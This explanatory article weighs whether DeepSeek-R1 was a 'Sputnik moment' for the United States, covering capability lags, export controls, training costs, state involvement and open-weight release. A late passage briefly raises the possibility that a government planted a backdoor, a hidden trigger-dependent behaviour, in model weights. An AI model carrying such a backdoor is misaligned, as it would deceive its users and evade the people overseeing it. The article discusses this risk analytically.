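# Was DeepSeek-R1 a Sputnik moment? The critiques by ChinaTalk's guests, Jeffrey Ding and other China analysts

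## What did people mean by calling DeepSeek-R1 a Sputnik moment?

DeepSeek-R1 is an AI language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it for free, and DeepSeek said it performed as well as o1, a model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. On 26 January the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into space in 1957. Columnists and other investors repeated the phrase within days. Several analysts thought the comparison misread what had happened, while others attacked the beliefs behind it without mentioning Sputnik.

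### The events of January 2025

R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and few people in the West paid attention at first. The investor Kevin Xu, speaking in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, estimated that Western observers needed about a week to grasp what it meant. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed parity with o1 and offered six smaller models alongside the main one. Xu thought R1 got an unplanned lift that same week when OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, at the White House. The plan contrasted awkwardly with a model that seemed to have cost very little to train.

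Andreessen posted his remark on Sunday 26 January. By the next morning, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store chart (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, Fortune). That Monday, Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, lost nearly 17% of its market value, about $589 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). No company in US history had lost so much in a single day (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*).

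The crash is weaker evidence about China's standing than its size suggests. Huw Roberts wrote in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* that investors panicked because they now expected competitive models to need less computing power and Chinese firms to offer stiffer competition. The first expectation would have hurt Nvidia just as much if an American laboratory had published R1. Nvidia's shares also recovered quickly. They regained about 9% the next day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, and later in February CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that they had made up most of the loss.

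On the Monday of the crash, Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, a phrase DW used in the headline *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). In the same speech he welcomed the news, because American firms could now hope to get the same results for less money. Xu, who once worked in Barack Obama's press office, heard his remarks as tough love.

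The Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep over the radio, according to *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). But the launch persuaded many Americans that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in rocketry, and a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a warhead. President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security, and the government founded NASA that year. Americans also began to doubt their schools and factories. Funding for the National Science Foundation tripled in a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act (NDEA) to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

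### The technology in dispute

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, explained that such models break a task into chunks, notice mistakes and backtrack. They learn this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. OpenAI started this line of work with o1 in September 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek had a first version of R1 a couple of months later. That speed made DeepSeek a fast follower, a firm that reproduces a leader's advance soon after the leader has shown it is possible.

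Compute means the chips and chip time used to train and run AI models. Reasoning models use a lot of it even after training. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation from before R1's release, RAND Corporation researcher Lennart Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second but might now take ten, during which its chips can't serve anyone else. So a model that is cheap to train may still need many chips once millions of people want to use it.

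Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's compute with export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the original rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, and CSET thought it entirely plausible that the company had bought its H800s legally before the rules changed.

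DeepSeek published R1's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. This makes R1 an open-weight model, which others can download, run on their own machines and modify. Xu pointed to the American search start-up Perplexity, which soon ran R1 on servers in the United States, and to Microsoft, which added it to its Azure cloud service. DeepSeek also encouraged distillation, which means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. It had made its six small models from R1 this way, and its licence let anyone else do the same.

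### Two senses of "Sputnik moment"

People could mean two things by the phrase. In the capability sense, a Sputnik moment is an event showing that a rival has moved ahead in an important technology. Roberts, writing for RUSI, defined a genuine Sputnik moment in AI as one in which China surpassed American capabilities. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) made a version of this claim, arguing that a Chinese model had become as good as the leading American ones.

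In the reaction sense, a Sputnik moment is a shock that moves a country to mobilise, whether or not the rival is ahead. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, explained the phrase in *DeepSeek* as a wake-up call that should sow doubt about American competitiveness and spur new investment. Critics and supporters could easily misunderstand each other if they use different senses of the phrase. Test results that put R1 behind the best American models are strong evidence against the capability sense, but they don't refute the reaction sense, because a country can mobilise over a mistaken belief.

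Andreessen's post was one short sentence and gave no reasons, so readers had to supply the meaning. Hetzner took it to mean that China had caught up and was perhaps about to pull ahead, and Alice Han, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, took it to express fear of the same thing. It is natural to read the post this way, as a claim about China's capability. In another post, which appears in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, Andreessen described R1 as one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen. But he also called it, as open source, "a profound gift to the world", which few Americans would have said of Sputnik in 1957. He plainly thought R1 was a great technical advance, but it is harder to tell whether he thought China had overtaken the United States.

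Alex Rampell, a colleague at Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, mainly used the reaction sense. Five days after the post, he called the analogy "a bit imprecise" and thought it probably understated the event. He wrote that a company needs a year to replace a rocket that explodes but can copy software to every phone at once, and that the space race was mainly about weapons, whereas AI could enter almost every kind of work. He liked the comparison for the effect it might have, since DeepSeek could "light a fire" under government and business. Eisenhower's government had responded to Sputnik in 1958 by founding agencies and spending public money, but Rampell wanted light regulation and more open-source AI from American companies. His firm invests in technology start-ups, which stand to gain from both.

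The columnist Fareed Zakaria used "Sputnik moment" in the capability sense in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, and thought R1 was in some ways a much bigger event than the original. He argued that Sputnik was a contest between two countries' space programmes, and that few people at the time believed the Soviet economy in general was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek, by contrast, was a private company that had worked cheaply, in what he considered the most important technology for the future, despite American efforts to preserve a lead.

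This argument depends mostly on the word "private". A government can reach the frontier in one field by concentrating money and talent there, even while the rest of its economy lags behind. A private firm that reaches the frontier with its own resources suggests that the country's strength is broader. Zakaria admitted that he did not know whether the description was accurate, because it was unclear how much R1 had really cost, how much DeepSeek had relied on American models, and how much hidden help, if any, it had received from the Chinese government. His inference also assumes that DeepSeek is fairly typical of Chinese firms. Xu maintained in his interview with ChinaTalk that it was not at all typical.

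### Four claims inside the analogy

At full strength the comparison with 1957 makes four claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. *The rival has drawn level or moved ahead.* Sputnik did something that no American satellite had done. For R1, the relevant comparison is with the best models that American companies had in January 2025, which is a harder test than matching o1, by then four months old.
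2. *The feat is a state's.* The Soviet government built and launched Sputnik. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so the matter turns on how far Beijing paid for or directed its work.
3. *The rival keeps the method to itself.* American engineers could not download Sputnik. They could download R1, and what remains to be settled is how much of DeepSeek's method they could reproduce from the material it published.
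4. *The right response is national mobilisation.* After 1957 this meant federal money for space, science and education. Someone who recommends the same for AI has to show that a shortage of such effort was the American weakness that R1 exposed.

Zakaria's column shows how loosely connected these ideas are, since he dropped the idea of a state project and thought R1 more important for that reason. While some people called for mobilisation, others drew a different lesson, that export controls had failed and should go. Rush Doshi, one of the fellows whose views Froman collected, divided the debate over controls into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers suspected that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, and they expected controls to keep working because future AI would need more compute. The hypers thought DeepSeek had shown it could cope with scarce compute, and that controls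 were therefore a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls. Most of the argument on ChinaTalk was about export controls, and very little of it was about the comparison with Sputnik.

### The critics

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. *DeepSeek*, by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), stressed that demand for compute remained strong. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years, regarded R1 as an early step in a new kind of AI and saw it as no reason to abandon export controls. Xu, a former GitHub employee who runs the investment firm Interconnected Capital, warned against generalising from one very unusual laboratory. *DeepSeek*, by Heim and Sihao Huang, argued that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, too recently to be called a failure. Chris Miller, the historian who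 wrote *Chip War*, observed in the conversation with Heim that most big Chinese technology firms had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as American ones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy (summarised in UBS's *AI diffusion*).

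These arguments undercut the label but do not reject it. Neither Brundage nor Xu used the word "Sputnik" in his ChinaTalk interview. Brundage could not have been answering Andreessen, because Schneider published their interview on 25 January, a day before Andreessen's post. Brundage was criticizing an op-ed that had taken DeepSeek as proof that export controls did not matter. Heim and Miller spoke before R1 was released publicly, and Ding's main text on Sputnik also predates the model.

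The people who rejected the label outright were mostly others. Andrew Sharp, writing for the technology newsletter Stratechery, objected that DeepSeek had published most of its work, as if the Russians had reached space and then explained in detail how they did it. Roberts found "few meaningful parallels" and little sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. Tim Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee in April that the analogy was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He said that DeepSeek had made no dramatic leap in capability, that its models were freely available, and that it depended on American chips and research, whereas Soviet engineers had used Soviet technology. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington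 think tank, also denies in its subtitle that R1 was a Sputnik moment. Yet it presents R1 and three other Chinese releases from the same month as probably the result of government coordination, which is closer to the Soviet case than Zakaria's account of a private firm.

Sharp and Fist denied that R1 was a feat like Sputnik, but they still wanted something like the reaction Sputnik provoked. Sharp considered the episode a healthy corrective to American complacency. Fist called for federal prizes for open-source AI, a government team to assess foreign models, and a research programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project to find out how AI models work internally. Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment could still come if China succeeded with a different approach to AI or, more slowly, if it made better use of cheap models across its economy.

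Han suggested in Engelsberg Ideas that historians might instead give the label to the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over a human player at the board game Go. The win alerted China's government and technologists to the American lead. In her account, DeepSeek is one of the products of that alarm.

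## Had China caught up with the United States?

R1 came close to the best model OpenAI was selling in January 2025, but OpenAI had already announced a better one. Estimates since then have mostly put the leading Chinese models three to nine months behind the leading American ones. So in terms of capability, R1 was probably not a Sputnik moment. ChinaTalk's guests spent most of their time on a harder question, which was whether China could stay that close with fewer chips.

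### The lag in January 2025

Brundage told Schneider that R1 had followed o1 by "about two months". He thought people were right to ask whether the gap was shrinking, because Western companies had held a significant lead with GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's earlier language models. His figure fits the first versions of the two models, but other pairs give quite different lags, going by the dates the research group Epoch AI lists for the American models.

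| OpenAI model | DeepSeek model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | R1 preview, November 2024 | about 2 months |
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | just over 4 months |
| Full o1, out by 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | about 5 weeks |

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. R1 scores about 139, between o1-mini (137), a small model that OpenAI released in the same month as the o1 preview, and the full o1 (143). American models therefore passed R1's level between 12 September and 17 December 2024, so the lag was at least five weeks and at most a little over four months. These bounds are rough because the margins of error overlap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explained that comparing a single pair of models can't show how large the lag is, because laboratories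 release models only every few weeks or months. The alternative is to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. Brundage doubted that DeepSeek could jump straight from o1's level to o3's, as OpenAI had done with its much larger stock of chips. On Epoch AI's index he was right about DeepSeek, whose V3.2 model of December 2025 still scored about two points below o3, although that difference is within the margin of error. But Alibaba, another Chinese company, had come within two points of o3 by July 2025, three months after o3's release.

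Brundage also thought that a close race at this stage was weak evidence about later stages. He compared R1, o1 and their rivals from Google and Alibaba with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could translate and summarise a little, but not reliably. The new models were the first reasoning models that worked at all. The main idea behind them was simple and several companies had found it, but no one had yet used enormous amounts of compute to develop it. He expected chips to matter more once companies did.

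### Why it costs less to follow

On 26 January 2025, the day of Andreessen's post, the investor Guangmi Li gathered Chinese AI researchers and investors in Beijing for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues translated the notes for ChinaTalk. The participants estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the compute the leader needed. They gave no calculation, and the notes don't name the speakers, so the estimate is best read as an informed guess.

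A leader doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, so it has to train many models, and much of its compute goes into attempts that outsiders never see. Once one succeeds, a follower knows the goal is reachable and can aim for it from the start, checking its progress against the leader's results. The follower still has to do difficult engineering, but it wastes fewer experiments.

Reasoning models were especially easy to imitate. Brundage recalled spending months arguing with people who were sure that o1 relied on an elaborate search technique, when it was basically reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then showed publicly that the simple approach worked. Within days, a researcher at Berkeley announced a replication in which the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The participants in Beijing likewise thought that developing R1 had not been particularly hard, since a reasoning model needs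 no major change in architecture.

Distillation can make following even cheaper, because the follower pays for the leader's answers but not for the research behind them. However, a second translation of the Beijing notes, by The Low Down, includes warnings that distillation makes a model's outputs less varied, which limits how good it can become, and that a company that depends on distillation may be unprepared when the technology changes. The participants concluded that no one could surpass OpenAI by distillation alone.

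The translations contradict each other about compute in the long run. In ChinaTalk's version, questions about computing power will remain, while in The Low Down's, compute will not be a limiting factor. ChinaTalk presented its version as a core conclusion of the session and as support for its own guests. In both translations, every company was short of compute at the time and explorers need more of it than followers do, so the session is good evidence for those claims but poor evidence about the long run.

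Distinguishing leading from following also helps explain the famous $5.6 million training cost. Roberts, writing for RUSI, compared it with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but noted that it left out hardware, labour and experiments. It covers only V3, so it also leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour, $5.6 million pays for about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. That is a plausible price for one successful training run, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have spent if it had needed to invent reasoning models itself.

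A later model's lower training cost is unsurprising. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that the compute needed for any given capability falls over time, and gave the example of a task that once took 500 chip-hours and now takes 100. DeepSeek's engineers were clearly very good, and may have been ahead of most others in efficiency. But the participants in Beijing thought that China was still replicating other people's solutions, and that the next gap would depend on who came up with the next idea as important as reasoning.

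### Chips and export controls

Because R1 seemed to show that a follower needs little compute, Brundage worried that it would become the standard argument against export controls and that companies such as Nvidia would use it to get them relaxed. He countered that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

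Brundage's argument would hold even if DeepSeek had fully caught up in quality. If both countries had the best possible reasoning model, each would still want to run many copies at once, for medicine, coding and cyber operations, and to let each copy work longer on hard problems. He compared the extra working time to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute.

He also distinguished an imperfect policy from a counterproductive one. Export controls are imperfect if Chinese companies keep making progress, or if they learn to use chips more efficiently because chips are scarce. The controls are counterproductive only if China ends up stronger than it would have been without them. R1 is evidence that the controls are imperfect. To show that they were counterproductive, a critic would need to estimate what DeepSeek could have done with unlimited chips, which isn't possible from R1 alone.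 The distinction doesn't prove that the policy works, though. Brundage admitted he was unsure whether the controls had made China invest more in producing its own chips, which is the most obvious way they could backfire.

Before R1's release, Heim argued that the United States had lost a year because its first export controls let Nvidia sell the H800, which he considered just as effective as the banned chips. He had heard that DeepSeek had 20,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, while the participants in Beijing put the company's holdings at 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. On either estimate, DeepSeek had several times as many chips as it used to train V3. Heim expected the controls to have more effect on training if future models needed millions of chips.

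Heim expected the chip shortage to affect the running of models as well. A company with too few chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. It would then collect less data and revenue, and could buy fewer chips for its next model. In the same conversation, Chris Miller pointed out that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States. He thought this could mean that China wasn't short of chips, or that demand for them was low. If demand was low, the shortage Heim expected would appear only when Chinese models became popular.

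An argument about delay can explain away almost any Chinese achievement, because a supporter of the controls can reply that they have not had enough time to work. Heim's version is better because he makes predictions. As training runs grow, the gap in capability should tend to widen, and Chinese companies should struggle to serve their users.

Two of the analysts who rejected the Sputnik label disagreed about what R1 showed about export controls. Roberts thought the controls had not yet had their full effect, because DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the United States restricted them. He added that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with more compute. In the CSIS commentary, Yasir Atalan wrote that R1 had arrived "contrary to what export controls promised" and showed how quickly China could innovate around them. He still rejected the Sputnik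 comparison, because Chinese models depended on American hardware and because AI advances step by step, unlike a race to launch the first satellite.

Each was right about a different set of rules. DeepSeek did engineer its way around the 2022 rules by getting excellent results from the H800. But R1 was not a test of the 2023 rules, which banned that chip. Atalan also agreed with Heim that the likely bottleneck was chips for running models. He expected a shortage of them to stop China from offering AI services worldwide, though he called for narrower controls with better enforcement.

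### The gap in 2026

Measurements since R1 mostly support the view that the United States was still ahead. Epoch AI, using data into December 2025, found that every model to lead its index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reached a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind American models (CAISI, 2026). It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, so a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated each model's ability from thousands of right and wrong answers, then looked up when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro scored 800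 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which on CAISI's scale gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times the odds of solving any given task.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private ones are more trustworthy here. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. Still, outsiders can't check the private tests, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls.

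Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the best evidence that China had caught up. As quoted by Business Today (2026), it said that the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. The index contradicts Epoch AI's finding that American models led throughout, so whether China had caught up depends partly on how performance is measured.

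A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long lag. On a test of graduate-level science in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but across all the tests Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of success. Strong models get similar scores on tests that have become easy for them, so the 2.7% and eight-month figures may reflect much the same gap.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking of text models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 still trailed the newest models from Anthropic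 and OpenAI on a broad index. It did worse in cybersecurity, where the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the leaders. The best American models wrote programs that took full control of their target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. This is strong evidence that K3 had not caught up in hacking, but it doesn't show how large the overall gap was.

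Reports from the autumn differ on whether China was catching up. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at a record low of about 3%. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

K3 weakens part of Brundage's case. The newsletter Interconnects attributed R1 to a quick change of direction, but K3 to scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic had. Brundage had expected American companies to benefit from their chips when scaling. They may well have benefited, since K3 did not take the lead, but the gap had not widened as Heim thought it might.

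Heim's prediction about running models has proved more accurate. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarised a July 2026 *South China Morning Post* article. Fedasiuk believed that China had caught up in quality but that export controls were slowing its expansion. He saw the rivalry becoming a contest over infrastructure. Schneider had similarly argued, in the conversation with Heim and Miller, that any government wanting to excel in AI would need compute.

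Writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, in 2026, David Feith also expected compute to be decisive. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026 executives from Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up and partly blamed the chip controls. One analyst suspected the executives of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, which is a reason to give their pessimism somewhat less weight.

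### When a few months' lag is close enough

The best reply is that China is behind but the gap doesn't matter much. If Chinese models trail by eight months, they can do now what American models could do eight months ago, and many uses don't require anything newer. Some participants in Beijing thought that an open model with 95% of a closed model's ability could take over the market if the closed one cost too much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argued that China has dozens of laboratories strong enough to change the economics of AI, even though the top laboratories are American.

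Cybersecurity shows why this reply is strong. K3 was well behind the American models, yet in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. Still, an American lead in hacking does little to protect a company with weak security if anyone can download a model good enough to break in. The lag was also shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

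This is a good reason to have taken R1 seriously, and it could justify a Sputnik-like reaction. But a short lead might be worth more in AI than in other technologies. Heim pointed out that AI models increasingly help with AI research, so a country with ten times the compute could put roughly ten times as many models to work on it. A lead of a few months could then grow quickly, though the measured gap between American and Chinese models had not grown quickly as of the summer of 2026.

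## Was R1 a state project with a secret method, as Sputnik was?

R1 was probably not a state project, and its method was mostly public. A hedge fund paid for the work, and DeepSeek gave away the finished model along with a paper describing the training. The argument that the government was secretly involved rests mainly on the release date. But an open model can serve Chinese interests, and by late 2026 Beijing was claiming more authority over which models Chinese companies could give away.

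### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions. According to Mok, Liang had been accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021. Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was more like a university laboratory than a company. It was under no pressure to make money, probably had no sales team, and priced access to its models roughly at cost.

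Xu thought the hedge fund explained much of the engineering too. Funds that trade by algorithm tend to run their own computers to get the most speed out of them, and he believed Liang's fund had run its own data centre since about 2019. Its engineers were used to fitting software closely to particular machines. A researcher with an idea in the middle of the night could also test it without waiting two weeks for chips.

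Schneider put the staff at about 150 engineers, roughly the size of OpenAI in 2020. A headhunter said DeepSeek wanted people with at most three to five years of experience. Xu said essentially all of the staff had trained at Chinese universities. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy analyst, told IGCC, a University of California research institute, that most had not studied abroad.

China's industrial policy for chips has worked differently. Xu cited SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, which hired a veteran of Samsung and the Taiwanese firm TSMC, and then drew on state subsidies. That approach suits a company trying to do something others already know how to do. Xu thought experience counted for much less in AI research, where every laboratory was within a few months of the limit of what anyone knew how to do. Liang had also tried and failed to raise venture capital, which he probably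 would not have needed if Beijing had been backing DeepSeek from the start.

Xu therefore warned against reading a national pattern into DeepSeek's success. People in China were doing this too. The editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review* presented DeepSeek as a socialist alternative to America's "runaway tech capital", according to Lu in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* Jeffrey Ding, who published Lu's analysis in his newsletter, found some of the editors' comparisons "overly crude". The socialist label also fits DeepSeek poorly because the company is backed by a hedge fund.

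The warning was sound in January 2025, but it has proved less reliable as a guide to what other Chinese companies could do. Xu named Moonshot and Alibaba as laboratories that, unlike DeepSeek, had to answer to investors or meet commercial goals. Both have since come close to matching the best American models, so DeepSeek's unusual arrangements can't have been necessary for doing so. This gives some support to Zakaria's view that R1 reflected a broader strength in Chinese industry.

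DeepSeek has also become less unusual. In October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Xu's guess that the old structure would last at least another year or two was about right.

### The timing of the release

In the CSIS commentary, Yasir Atalan inferred government coordination. His only evidence was that DeepSeek and three other Chinese laboratories announced models shortly before the Lunar New Year.

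Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, made the narrower accusation that the release on Trump's inauguration day was "clearly intended to rattle the public's confidence" in American leadership. They compared it to Huawei's launch of a product during American commerce secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to China. They added that DeepSeek had published test results for a preview of R1 in November, which suggested that it could have chosen another date. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, also said the timing appeared calculated.

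Xu dismissed such theories as "conspiracy theory mumbo jumbo". DeepSeek had released V3 on the day after Christmas, which he considered the worst possible time to attract Western attention. Inauguration day was little better, because Western attention was on Trump. He thought the only real deadline was the Lunar New Year, on 29 January. Chinese companies rush to finish products before that holiday, much as American ones do before Christmas.

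His explanation is the better one. A shared holiday deadline would produce a cluster of releases without anyone coordinating them, so it explains both Atalan's evidence and DeepSeek's date. The November preview proves little, since OpenAI took about three months to go from its o1 preview to the full model. Someone at DeepSeek may still have liked the date, but a company can time a release for publicity without government orders, and Heim and Huang did not claim there were any.

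The government had certainly noticed DeepSeek by then. Shortly before the holiday, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting with prominent figures from various fields, where Liang reportedly told him that DeepSeek needed more chips. That sounds more like a complaint from a businessman than from the head of a state programme. Xu also mentioned that a Chinese ministry had set a target of two or three internationally known open-source projects by 2025. DeepSeek could count towards that target even if the ministry had not helped it.

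### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and described its training method in a paper. OpenAI, an American company, had published no such paper on its own reasoning model, o1, and kept that model's training method secret.

DeepSeek did withhold its training data and training code. Within a week, a team at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had started a project to reproduce R1 with open data and code. Turing Post's *Curiosity, Open Source, and Timing* includes the project in its reading list. The missing data were not a very serious obstacle. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 curated examples to turn other models into reasoning models, and anyone could have R1 write similar ones.

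DeepSeek was more secretive about itself than about its method. Liang gave few interviews, and according to Xu he worshipped Jim Simons, the founder of the secretive hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Outsiders disagreed about how many chips Liang had. Heim and Huang cited a report of 50,000 H800s, far above the guess of 3,000 in the Beijing discussion. DeepSeek's published costs also left out experiments, so rivals could learn how to copy R1 but not how much it had cost to develop.

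DeepSeek may not have had much to hide. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* contains an essay by a Chinese engineer who argued that R1 came from pushing known techniques to their limits. He wrote that DeepSeek had drawn on public research papers, open-source code and shared engineering practice, and had invented no new mathematics. He thought any team with enough money and skill could have done the same. He was attacking American export controls, so he had reason to describe progress as unstoppable, but Brundage, who supported the controls, was also unsurprised by the method.

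### Who gains from a published model

Microsoft and Perplexity offered R1 to their customers within days. A business that used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud paid Microsoft, and DeepSeek earned nothing. Xu expected the demand to come from routine office work, such as summarising customer-service scripts, for which OpenAI's prices were probably too high.

Published techniques are also especially useful to companies with many chips. Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" lets a small company reach a capability level it could not afford before. The "performance effect" lets a company with large clusters spend the savings on a stronger model. American companies had the largest clusters, so they stood to gain most from the performance effect. A cheap open model could still hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by making it harder for them to charge high prices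 for closed models.

The case against welcoming R1 is that much of the world might come to depend on Chinese models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, it should be American. He complained that DeepSeek's model would not criticise Xi Jinping and would deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre had happened. Xu observed that Zuckerberg had used versions of this argument for years to oppose regulation of Meta, which published its own open model, Llama.

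Schneider thought the worry about censorship was overblown, since almost none of the questions people ask chatbots are about Tiananmen or Xi. Xu agreed that few people would ask, but thought it was a problem if those who did were denied the information. He had tested the models and found that the answers depended on where the model ran. On DeepSeek's own website, a layer of software around the model blocked sensitive answers. A copy on his laptop behaved very differently, and Perplexity promised its users an uncensored version. He thought most of the censorship happened in the hosted service, though some was in the model.

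Graham Webster (2026) also wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights, which moving a model to an American server doesn't remove. Brundage raised the more worrying possibility in his ChinaTalk interview that a government might have planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions). He had no evidence of one and said only that researchers had not investigated the risk enough. A user can check for censorship by asking about Tiananmen, but has no such simple test for a backdoor.

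China could also gain influence without controlling the models' output. Xu recalled Foreign Minister Wang Yi telling the United Nations that China wanted to use open-source AI to help poorer countries. Webster suggested that people who build on Chinese models might view China more favorably, and that users of Alibaba's Qwen models might buy more from Chinese cloud companies. These are real advantages, but any successful exporter has similar ones.

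Schneider was more concerned about hardware. DeepSeek's models could run on Ascend 910 chips, made by the Chinese electronics company Huawei. If developers around the world settled on DeepSeek, and DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei, Huawei's chips would become more attractive even though they were worse than Nvidia's. Cloud companies outside China might buy them too, especially where American rules made Nvidia chips hard to get. Schneider compared this to how Huawei had outcompeted Ericsson and Nokia in telecoms equipment.

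Xu thought the main obstacle was CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have built so much on CUDA that many would stay with Nvidia even if Huawei's hardware were better. But DeepSeek's engineers had written instructions at a layer below CUDA, closer to the hardware. If they shared what they knew, they could help Huawei improve its software, which might begin to weaken one of America's less visible advantages.

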